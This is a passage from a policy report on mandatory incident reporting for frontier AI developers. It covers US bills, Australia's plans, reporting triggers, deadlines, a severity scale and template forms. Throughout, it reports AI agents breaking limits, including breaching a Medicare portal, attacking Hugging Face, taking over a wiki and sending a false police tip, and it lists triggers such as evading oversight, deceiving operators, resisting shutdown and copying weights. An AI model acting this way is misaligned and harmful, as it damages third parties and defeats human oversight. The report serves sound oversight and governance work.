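But a company guided only by the risk of exposure might never have told Services Australia, and Anthropic might have kept quiet about the break-ins and the police tip that nobody else had noticed. Both companies volunteered bad news that outsiders were unlikely to find, which is good evidence that some developers will report without being forced to.

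Outside events partly prompted these disclosures, though. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records after the attack on Hugging Face became public, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose that attack. By then reporters, lawmakers and competitors' staff were looking for similar cases, so an unreported incident was more likely to be exposed. OpenAI has also publicly promised to search its old tests, which makes future silence more noticeable.

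Several facts reached the public through sources other than Anthropic. Australians heard about the Medicare breach from their prime minister, Transluce recorded the attack on the US Education Department's website, and a State Department official gave the timing of Claude's visa applications. Outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find the fourth break-in, which its own search had missed.

Voluntary reporting also became faster in at least one case. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Jason Kwon of OpenAI told Australian lawmakers that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it notify the New South Wales government of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar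 cases on Australian sites.

The record does not show how often developers stay silent, because undisclosed incidents do not appear in it. Nobody can tell how long developers will remain this open once public attention moves on. The record supports keeping a voluntary channel, but it does not guarantee that governments will hear about the next serious incident.

### Proposals before the US Congress

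Lawmakers and companies have put forward several plans for compulsory reporting. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What developers would report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Loss-of-control behaviour, weight theft, dangerous capabilities and some near-misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing danger | Commerce Department | In a House committee |
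| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incidents, most without any need for harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Commerce; police in the 24-hour cases | One of its two authors is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Major safety incidents | 72 hours for outside evaluators | Commerce | Private draft |
| Cantwell's framework | Material safety and security incidents | "Promptly" | Not yet specified | Principles without bill text |

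Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) on 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had occurred:

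- a model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- someone stole model weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model tried to copy its own weights out
- a model showed capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, in a way the developer believed could seriously affect national security or public safety
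- one of these events was likely and would have been serious, but only luck or somebody else's action prevented it

Commerce could add other triggers by regulation. If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the bill would give the department 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. This deadline would not apply to developers.

This list covers far more than California's law. If it had applied to OpenAI in May 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report to Commerce in early June, after staff saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The bill exempts behaviour that testers deliberately provoke, unless it suggests what the model would do in normal use.

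The bill is also broad enough that Commerce could receive a report every time an agent tried a forbidden command. The trigger for evading oversight or gaining unauthorised access has no minimum severity, and the federal guidance warns developers to expect agents to exploit faults frequently. The bill directs the department to avoid undue burdens, so Commerce would probably need to define a threshold.

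A bigger weakness is that Moran's bill does not require testing. A developer that never tests its model's knowledge of biology will never "know" that the model has a dangerous capability, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell described.

The *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) goes further on this point. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The organisation would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

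The bill uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, but unlike in California, weight theft and loss of control count even if nobody is injured. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. Members of the public could also file confidential reports, a form of the citizen reporting that Dixon and Frase recommend.

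Both bills would fine a company for each day a violation continues, up to $2 million a day under Moran's bill and $1 million under the FRONTIER Act. In the earlier example, reporting was the cheaper choice only if the fine exceeded $30 million. The maximum fine would pass that level when a report was 16 days late under Moran's bill and 31 days late under the FRONTIER Act. Actual fines could be much lower, since Moran's bill requires Commerce to consider good-faith efforts to comply.

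Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It builds on a framework the company published in June, which would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to test for serious risks and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so officials would not depend entirely on the developer. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which would benefit Anthropic because it has to follow those laws.

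Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would report events including loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. The government and outside groups would also test models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so she has moved towards compulsory measures.

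The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was expanding the FRONTIER Act's incident reporting and might proceed without Obernolte. It also describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which Moran chairs with two Democrats. Caucus members plan to help write bills and, after an AI incident, to assess what went wrong and inform Congress's response. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for compulsory incident reporting.

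Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. AP found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law. President Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, could also veto whatever Congress passes.

### What Australia has decided

News reports of the Australian government's 10 November announcement appeared to conflict. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make companies report immediately when their models "go rogue". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that officials would consider such a rule but no new duty existed. They differ because the government responded to a review and announced plans for legislation on the same day.

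The review examined the government's handling of the Medicare breach and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". By accepting it, the government committed only to considering the idea. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included "mandatory AI company reporting", which goes further than the quoted wording. The government has not published the review's findings.

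Australia's separate legislative plan is firmer. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes proposed Australian AI Standards that would require frontier developers to report incidents promptly and let independent evaluators examine their models. A new regulator would enforce the standards. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says the government confirmed that it would write these rules into law. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's account, says only that the government will consider them.

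Australia has announced that it intends to make reporting compulsory, and Reuters reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. In September, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, hoped to introduce bills before the end of 2026. According to Infobae, the government's statement gives no reporting deadline and does not define when a model is out of control.

That definition will matter because a law that required reports only of serious harm would not cover the Medicare breach that prompted it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the breach's impact "relatively minor".

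Australia's joint parliamentary committee on AI has since published a final report with 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports. It recommends giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to developers' systems, which would make it harder for a company to avoid learning about a problem. Regulators could not use the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. The government is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models. Unless prosecutors are also barred from using the information in these compulsory reports, a company might hesitate to describe an incident that could lead to a criminal charge.

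### Industry objections and the replies

Companies object most strongly to following many different rules. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a comparable federal or European scheme. Roll Call reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

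A single form and deadline would save companies work without weakening safety. Overriding state law is riskier, because a federal duty may take years to start. More than four years after Congress ordered compulsory reporting of cyber incidents, the final rule was still not in force. If a new AI law cancelled state duties on the day it passed, but its own duties depended on later regulations, developers could have no duty to report in the meantime. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Congress could also leave state duties in force until the federal system was ready.

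Developers may also worry that a report will become evidence against them. Moran's bill would largely address this concern by barring the use of a report in lawsuits, prosecutions or regulatory action against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a danger. Victims and officials could still hold the company responsible using information from elsewhere. But in many control incidents the developer holds almost all the evidence, so a victim might know that a report exists and still be unable to prove what happened.

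Kwon's explanation for the Medicare delay raises the practical objection that early reports can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, changed its view of why its July cases had happened after giving its first account of them. But a wrong first report can still be useful if it gives the correct date and victim. Moran's bill requires details only "to the extent known at the time", with updates as more information becomes available.

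Compulsory reporting could also slow companies down while foreign competitors face no such duty. Filing a report should cost little for a business that spends billions of dollars a year on AI. Investigating an incident costs more, but a careful developer would have to do that anyway. The objection is stronger against bills that combine reporting with other government powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring, so a developer's report could lead to an order halting its most valuable product. The companies that officials most need to hear from would then have a strong reason to stay silent.

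## What must be reported, how fast and in what form

In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Under any reporting system, someone at the company has to decide whether to report an event, and that decision depends heavily on how the rule defines a reportable event.

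OpenAI has since adopted a procedure for public disclosure. Under a framework it released on 16 September, researchers report unintended model behaviour to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no explicit standards for which cases to disclose or what a report should contain, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company is also working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

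### Four kinds of trigger

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim trace how an incident develops. It starts with a hazard, such as a gap in a test network's firewall. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world, and then an incident if something happens that causes harm or could have caused it. Wei and Heim call a harmless incident a near-miss. That includes an agent's harmless escape, which the federal guidance of October 2026 counts as a control incident.

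Some triggers make a report due earlier in this sequence than others. The table shows which of the five kinds of finding a government would learn about under each trigger.

| Trigger | Dangerous capability | Control incident | Near-miss | Security breach | Serious misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold: deaths, injuries or losses above a set level | No | Only after serious damage | No | Only after the breach leads to serious damage | Only after serious damage |
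| Named events: a published list, such as theft of model weights | Only if the list includes test results | If on the list | Only if the list includes failed safeguards | If on the list | If on the list |
| Capability threshold: a test result fixed in advance | Yes, if the developer runs the test | No | No | No | No |
| Significance: anything that should change a government's view of the risk | If the developer thinks it matters | If the developer thinks it matters | If the developer thinks it matters | If the developer thinks it matters | If the developer thinks it matters |

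Reporting thresholds based on harm produce few reports, and anyone can check whether an event has met them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that most official definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, depend on harm that has already happened. But a developer can often see a danger without being able to see whether it leads to harm. If a model helps a user with a biological weapon, the developer has a record of the conversation but cannot observe any attack that follows.

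*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The paper's list of events that need immediate attention includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, model weights leaving the developer's control, and the developer losing control of a model.

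Gomez and colleagues then applied an eight-part test to ten incidents to see which would need an international response. Five did, two called for a lesser alert and three needed no response. One of those three was a school shooting. OpenAI had allegedly not alerted the authorities after its systems flagged the future attacker's violent conversations. The test excluded the case because AI had not caused the attack. That may be reasonable for international coordination, but police would have wanted the warning, so a national rule on serious misuse should not require proof that the model caused the harm. Ten cases are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently.

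A list of named events is easier to apply, but companies can use any gaps in it to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Vague wording can also lead to underreporting. When US car safety rules were unclear about which documents on defects manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a fault was related to safety, and one of them later recalled its cars for that fault.

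Of the first three triggers, only a capability threshold is designed for findings where no event has occurred. It works only if the developer writes it down before the test. Otherwise, staff who dislike a result can decide afterwards that it was too low to matter. The developer also has to specify the test conditions in the threshold, because a model with better tools or more attempts will score higher.

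The broadest trigger would cover surprises that nobody thought to list. But it would also have let OpenAI avoid reporting the wiki, since behaviour that resembles earlier behaviour arguably doesn't change anyone's view of the risk. Officials could hardly punish a company for an honest disagreement about what matters. This trigger therefore suits a voluntary channel better than a legal duty.

For compulsory reports, a short list could combine named events with a capability threshold:

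- someone copies or steals model weights without permission, or gets past at least one safeguard in an attempt to
- an agent reaches or acts on a system that its operator had not approved for the task
- an agent disables, evades or falsifies the monitoring of its work
- a test result crosses a danger threshold that the developer or a regulator set in advance
- a user turns a model to serious harm, or the developer has good reason to think a user is about to

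None of these requires the developer to decide whether an agent meant to deceive anyone or whether catastrophic risk has risen. The second would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It would also cover much smaller events. In April 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI agents that were struggling to share files with one another put the files on the public internet. Officials do not need to hear about an event like that within a day, so the deadline should depend on severity.

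### Near-misses

Near-misses are useful because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near-misses in healthcare for every harmful event. Hoefer points out that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once.

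According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also assesses reporting systems partly on whether they explicitly cover near-misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that required near-miss reports as of April 2026.

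The two aims can conflict. If every near-miss needs a formal report, companies will have lawyers write them, and there may be too many to read. Parnes counted about 15 disclosed incidents in 2026 that reached an outside party. At 300 near-misses per incident, officials would have received 4,500 reports. The ratio in AI may be very different from the ratio in hospitals, but even a tenth as many reports would occupy a small office for months.

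One way to avoid this is to keep near-misses out of the compulsory system. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats related to weapons of mass destruction, and to make reports of near-misses and operational failures voluntary. This would keep the number of compulsory reports low, but it would also have left OpenAI free not to disclose its agents' unauthorised internet access in May 2026, which turned out to be the most valuable early warning of the year.

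A narrower duty could cover only near-misses in which no working safeguard remained, as the US nuclear rule on failed components suggests. If a supposedly sealed test environment had an open route to the internet and only luck prevented an escape, the developer would have to report the incident. If an agent tried a forbidden command and a monitor blocked it, the developer could include the attempt in a voluntary summary. The distinction depends on facts about the system, not on an estimate of how bad the outcome might have been.

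Voluntary reports of the rest would still need a common definition and enough context to compare them. Wei and Heim also found agreement in the safety literature that people who report their own near-misses should not be punished.

### Models that have not been released

A reporting duty that begins at release, such as the one Ortega proposes, would miss most of the control incidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing. The duty should instead apply from the start of training until the developer deletes the model. It should cover unfinished versions and versions without safeguards. It should also cover copies that a contractor is testing, since Anthropic's July cases happened in test environments that an outside firm ran.

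Kolt and colleagues go further and propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, the data and what the training rewards. Such a report describes plans, so no incident would trigger it. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due a set number of days before an event such as release, or once a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk, which is harder to define.

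A reporting deadline tied to a model's release is easy to enforce, but it never arrives if the company keeps the model for its own use. A reporting threshold based on test results works without a release, but only if somebody tests the model during training. A developer could therefore combine the two by running agreed tests at fixed points during training, reporting any result that crosses a threshold, and sending a summary before release or wide internal use, whichever comes first.

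### Four points in time

A reporting rule has to distinguish four points in time:

1. **Occurrence:** the agent acts, or the intruder gets in.
2. **Detection:** someone at the developer or its contractor first sees evidence of it.
3. **Decision:** the company concludes that the event meets the trigger.
4. **Notification:** the report reaches the authority.

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. New York's 72-hour period starts when a company determines that an incident occurred, so a company that takes three weeks to decide can still report on time. In the wiki case, OpenAI decided that the episode was not a security incident, so a period counted from a decision to report would never have begun.

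Counting from detection avoids this, but the rule must define detection. It could be the moment when any employee or contractor has facts that would make a competent person in that job suspect a listed event. US medical device rules similarly count from when any employee learns of a reportable event. Unread alerts are harder to handle. Companies would object if each of thousands of daily software alerts started the reporting period, but they should not gain time by ignoring alerts. The rule could start the period when a person reads the alert, and require someone to read the most serious alerts within a day.

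For dangerous-capability findings, where nothing has "occurred" outside a test, the equivalent dates are the day of the test and the day someone first sees a result above the threshold. The reporting period should start when someone first sees that result rather than after a later test confirms it, which could take weeks.

### What a deadline would have changed

The dates in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases are precise enough to test different deadlines. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. The company had logged the event by 12 August and told the government on 10 September. In the Philadelphia case, Claude sent a false tip on 18 July, Anthropic noticed on 28 September, and the police found out on 7 October.

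| Time allowed from detection | Medicare: notice due | Delay removed | Philadelphia: notice due | Delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days | 29 September | 8 days |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | 1 October | 6 days |
| 7 days | 19 August | 22 days | 5 October | 2 days |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | 13 October | None |

The Medicare figures use 12 August as the date of detection, but OpenAI could have noticed as early as 1 August. In that case, a 24-hour deadline would have removed 39 days of delay.

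Counted from 12 August, even a 24-hour deadline would have removed only about a third of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the notice. In the Philadelphia case, it would have removed 8 of 81 days, and a 15-day deadline would have allowed Anthropic to wait almost a week longer than it did. The rest of the delay in both cases came before detection, so a deadline that starts at detection cannot shorten it.

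A duty to monitor can speed up reporting more than a strict deadline can. If each company had been required to check its agents' activity within a week, and the checks had found these events, a 15-day reporting deadline would have made both notices due within 22 days of the event. With a 24-hour deadline and no such checks, the notices would have taken 55 and 73 days.

That result depends on checks that work, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a break-in. Some of the federal practices don't require searching old logs. According to The Vanguard USA, developers should define which actions each agent may take and place decoys called "canaries" in its environment to reveal when it has gone somewhere it should not.

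A shorter deadline would still have helped investigators. If the affected agencies kept their logs for the typical 90 days, a 24-hour deadline would have left Services Australia 35 days to save its logs instead of seven, and the Philadelphia police 17 days instead of nine.

### First notice, update and full account

A single reporting deadline is either so short that the company has to guess at causes or so long that officials learn too late to help. Wei and Heim suggest staged reports for the most serious AI incidents. The developer would report soon after discovery so that the government can decide whether to respond, then add details and the results of its investigation.

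A first notice should ask only for what the developer already knows. An update could follow within three days, then one each week until the developer has contained the problem. A full account could be due 60 days after detection. The EU's Code of Practice also allows 60 days for a final report, but counts them from when the incident is resolved, so a developer can delay the report by keeping the case open. If an investigation is still running after 60 days, the developer could submit what it has and list the open questions.

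Even a 24-hour notice is too slow for some events. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If an agent is still active in someone else's network, the first notice should be a phone call.

### A severity scale

The federal guidance leaves each company to design its own severity scores. A common scale could also set the deadlines. The draft below grades an event by its actual or likely effects, whichever are worse.

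| Level | Meaning | Example | First notice due after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contained | A safeguard fails, but another prevents any outside effect | A monitor stops an agent that has got past its tool restrictions | Voluntary, in a quarterly summary |
| 2. Limited | An agent breaks its limits with little effect, or only luck prevents an escape | Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 7 days |
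| 3. Serious | An agent or intruder gets into non-public systems or data | The Medicare breach | 72 hours |
| 4. Severe | Someone steals model weights, agents attack another organisation, a test result crosses a danger threshold, or a user causes serious harm | The attack on Hugging Face | 24 hours |
| 5. Emergency | Deaths or major disruption are imminent or under way, or the developer cannot stop an agent | An agent is still active in a hospital's network | Immediately, by phone |

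One case that Gomez and colleagues examined shows why likely effects should count. Researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored two or three out of five, but an attacker who used the tokens could have raised it to four or five.

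Scales also tend to understate harm spread across many events. Gomez and colleagues note that EU rules for financial companies count related technology failures as one incident if they share a root cause. An AI rule could do the same and raise the combined event by one level. OpenAI had warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026. The last, agents with administrator control of internal software, would be level 3 by itself, with a notice due on 8 July. Under such a rule, if OpenAI had recognised that the events were connected, they would have reached level 4 and the notice would have been due on 6 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

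Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reporting trigger based on single events would either never apply or always apply. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting an abnormal change in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it long enough to know what is normal.

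A developer that grades its own incidents has an incentive to choose the lower grade. The notice should therefore include the facts behind the grade, so that an official can change the grade.

### The first notice

Most reporting channels available in late 2026 had no common form. Hoffman and Frase of CSET recommended that governments mandate reporting formats, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Standard fields make reports comparable and spare tired engineers from having to decide what to include.

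The table below sets out a short first notice, with the right-hand column filled in for an invented developer that has found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.

| Field | What to enter | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Name, role and a phone number that someone answers day and night | Head of testing, Example AI; duty phone number |
| Kind and level | One of the five kinds of finding, with a provisional severity level | Dangerous capability, level 4 |
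| Model | Name, version, release status and who can use it | Model Q, test version 3; unreleased; 40 employees had access |
| What happened | Three sentences at most | In a closed test, the model broke into simulated water-plant controls without human help. It succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. The danger threshold, set before the test, was 2 of 20. |
| Dates and times | Occurrence, detection, decision and notice | Test began 3 March 2027; result seen 5 March, 16:00; decision 6 March, 09:00; notice 6 March, 13:00 |
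| People at risk | Known or possible victims, and whether they know | Operators that use two common control products; not yet told |
| Current state | Whether the danger continues | No agent left the test network; the model still exists |
| Action so far | Steps to contain the problem | Access cut to 8 employees; release on hold |
| Evidence | What the developer has saved | Model version, transcripts, tool records and network logs |
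| Unknowns | What the developer cannot yet answer | Whether the attacks would work on a real plant; whether released models can do the same |
| Help needed | What the government could do now | A secure channel for technical details, and help reaching the software makers |
| Sensitive parts | What officials should not publish | The type of plant and the number of products |
| Next update | Date and time | By 9 March, 13:00 |

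The notice went out 21 hours after detection, and anyone at the company who knew about the test could have written it in an hour. It leaves out the product names and the attack method, which the developer would send separately to the people who need them. It gives the number of attempts and the threshold, because the claim "the model can hack water plants" would be alarming and almost useless without them. An official can see that the model succeeded 30% of the time, in a simulation, and that nobody has yet tried to confirm the result.

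The field for unknowns may matter most for candour, because a company that has to fill it in can admit ignorance without seeming evasive. Each later version should keep the earlier answers visible so that officials can see how the explanation changed. Anthropic's explanation, for example, changed between July and its later assessment.

### The full report

The full account has to explain why the event happened and let someone outside the company check the explanation. It could have these parts:

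| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Each step from the first warning sign, including alerts that staff dismissed |
| Model and set-up | The model's instructions, tools and permissions, and any public safeguards the developer had removed |
| Safeguards | Which ones failed, which ones worked and who knew of any weakness |
| Effects | The systems, data and people affected, and when the developer told them |
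| Cause | The most likely explanation, the evidence for it and other explanations the evidence allows |
| Capability tests | The method, the testers' skills, any added tools or training, and how much the model improves on methods without AI |
| Related events | Earlier events with a similar cause, including near-misses |
| Corrections | What the developer changed and how it tested the change |

The entries on capability tests come largely from Kolt and colleagues' checklists for cybersecurity and biology. They also cover whether independent experts took part, which helps a reader judge whether a low score means the model is safe or the test was weak.

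Some of this material should go only to government. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, an incident report describes the dangerous use, but details of the model's design, training methods, computing power and data go in a separate part of the file that only government receives. The two parts are sometimes hard to separate, because an explanation of why an agent ignored its limits may depend on how the company trained it. The developer could then describe the cause in terms that other companies can act on, such as "the training rewarded finishing the task even after a blocked command", and keep the technical details in the restricted part.

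Investigators may also want to reproduce the event. This is difficult because, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST workshop, participants noted that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. A written account cannot replace the original material, so the full report should state where the developer has stored the exact model version, the test environment and the logs, and how long it will keep them.

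## Who receives the report and what they do with it

The federal guidance of October 2026 splits a developer's reports among CISA, CAISSI and the NSA, but it is unclear which of them would warn an agent's targets or alert other developers. A standard process needs one coordinator to receive reports, judge their urgency and pass them to those who can act.

### Choosing a coordinator

The table compares six candidates. The entries are judgements based on each body's powers and record in late 2026.

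| Candidate | Expertise | Security clearance | Legal power | Independence | Developers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, part of a standards agency | Strong on AI models, but few staff | Partial | None over developers | Weakened in 2026 | Good |
| CISA, a cyber agency | Strong on networks, weak on biology | Yes | Subpoenas once CIRCIA takes effect, mainly for critical infrastructure | Answers to the president | Mixed |
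| NSA, an intelligence agency | Strong on cyberattacks and foreign spying | Yes | None over developers yet | Answers to the president, mostly in secret | Uncertain |
| Cal OES, a state office | Strong on emergencies, weak on AI | Limited | Cannot order a technical investigation | Outside White House control | Mixed |
| A new regulator | Must hire it | Possible | Potentially the strongest | Depends on the law | Lower, because it can punish |
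| An independent body | Can hire quickly | Limited | None | Depends on who pays | Good if it keeps secrets |

CAISI already tests frontier models and cannot fine anyone, so developers risk less by speaking openly to it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The center's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

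The centre's independence became doubtful during 2026. In April the White House asked its new director to resign within days of his arrival. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

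On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The October and November accounts may describe the same change. CAISSI still had no permanent director, so the head of NIST was filling in.

A coordinator close to the president could get other agencies to act quickly, and some people told the Associated Press that the arrangement might bring CAISSI more prominence and money. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute its findings. The arrangement could also lead developers to stop trusting a reporting system. The director who left in April had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with that company. A company in a similar dispute might hesitate to report its worst failure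 to CAISSI.

CISA already works with the operators of power grids and water plants, so it could warn them quickly. It knows much less about biological weapons or why an AI agent ignores its instructions, and it is still rebuilding its staff. The NSA can better tell whether a foreign government stole a model's weights. But analysts told the Hindustan Times that the government is unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and researchers if security agencies take control of AI testing. Developers may also fear that officials will delay a model after reading about its dangers.

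Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security matters, so the federal government will usually have to lead. A state office is still useful as a second recipient, because California would have its own copy if a federal agency suppressed a report.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had powers as a regulator to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require changes. An independent body would have none of these powers but could start work without new legislation. One precedent for such a body is Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws.

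For the United States, CAISSI is the best choice to receive reports if Congress protects it. It already has expertise in AI models, which takes years to build. It can borrow staff with security clearances and leave fines to another office, much as NASA collects aviation reports and the FAA enforces the rules. To protect CAISSI, Congress could give its director a fixed term, set deadlines for passing on warnings and let congressional auditors inspect a log of every report. Without such protections, an independent body would be a safer recipient for the voluntary reports.

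### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts, a group of AI policy researchers proposed a process called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability can help attackers or defenders, such as the ability to find software flaws. The process resembles how security researchers privately report a flaw to a software maker so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

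| Step | What the proposal asks for | What the US had in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Developers, hired testers, outside researchers and government testers look for dangerous capabilities | Mostly in place |
| Report | The finder sends a standard form to one coordinator, with legal protection; Congress makes reporting compulsory for developers | Voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA, without a common form |
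| Triage | The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger it is and how urgently someone must act | No common severity scale |
| Working groups | A lead agency for each kind of danger brings together other agencies, companies and researchers | A clearinghouse for software flaws and a planned group on AI in biology |
| Follow-up | The group confirms the danger, strengthens defences and keeps watching | Government testers share some findings with developers |

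The health department would lead on biological weapons, CISA on cyberattacks, the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. The coordinator would send each report to the whole group at once, so the agencies would know whom to work with. If a finding threatened hundreds of lives, the report would also go to the president and the National Security Council.

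In one of the proposal's examples, a model becomes able to break into critical infrastructure partway through training. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure and get them fixed, so when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

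That outcome depends on operators having a year to make repairs. If the hostile country catches up in three months, the coordinator should warn operators while CISA is still checking the result.

The proposal is less well suited to control incidents. It identifies no agency whose job clearly covers AI systems acting on their own, so it assigns these incidents to a team inside the coordinator's office. In 2024 they seemed to be a minor remaining category, but after the incidents of 2026 they could be the office's main job. The coordinator would then need staff who can investigate an agent's behaviour as well as staff who forward reports.

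The form would leave out a model's design, training data and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a rival system. Officials can judge the urgency of a first report without these details, which the restricted part of the full report could supply later.

### The national-security incident regime

The coordinated-disclosure proposal is mostly about where information should go. Ortega concentrates on what the recipient should be able to do with it, and proposes three phases:

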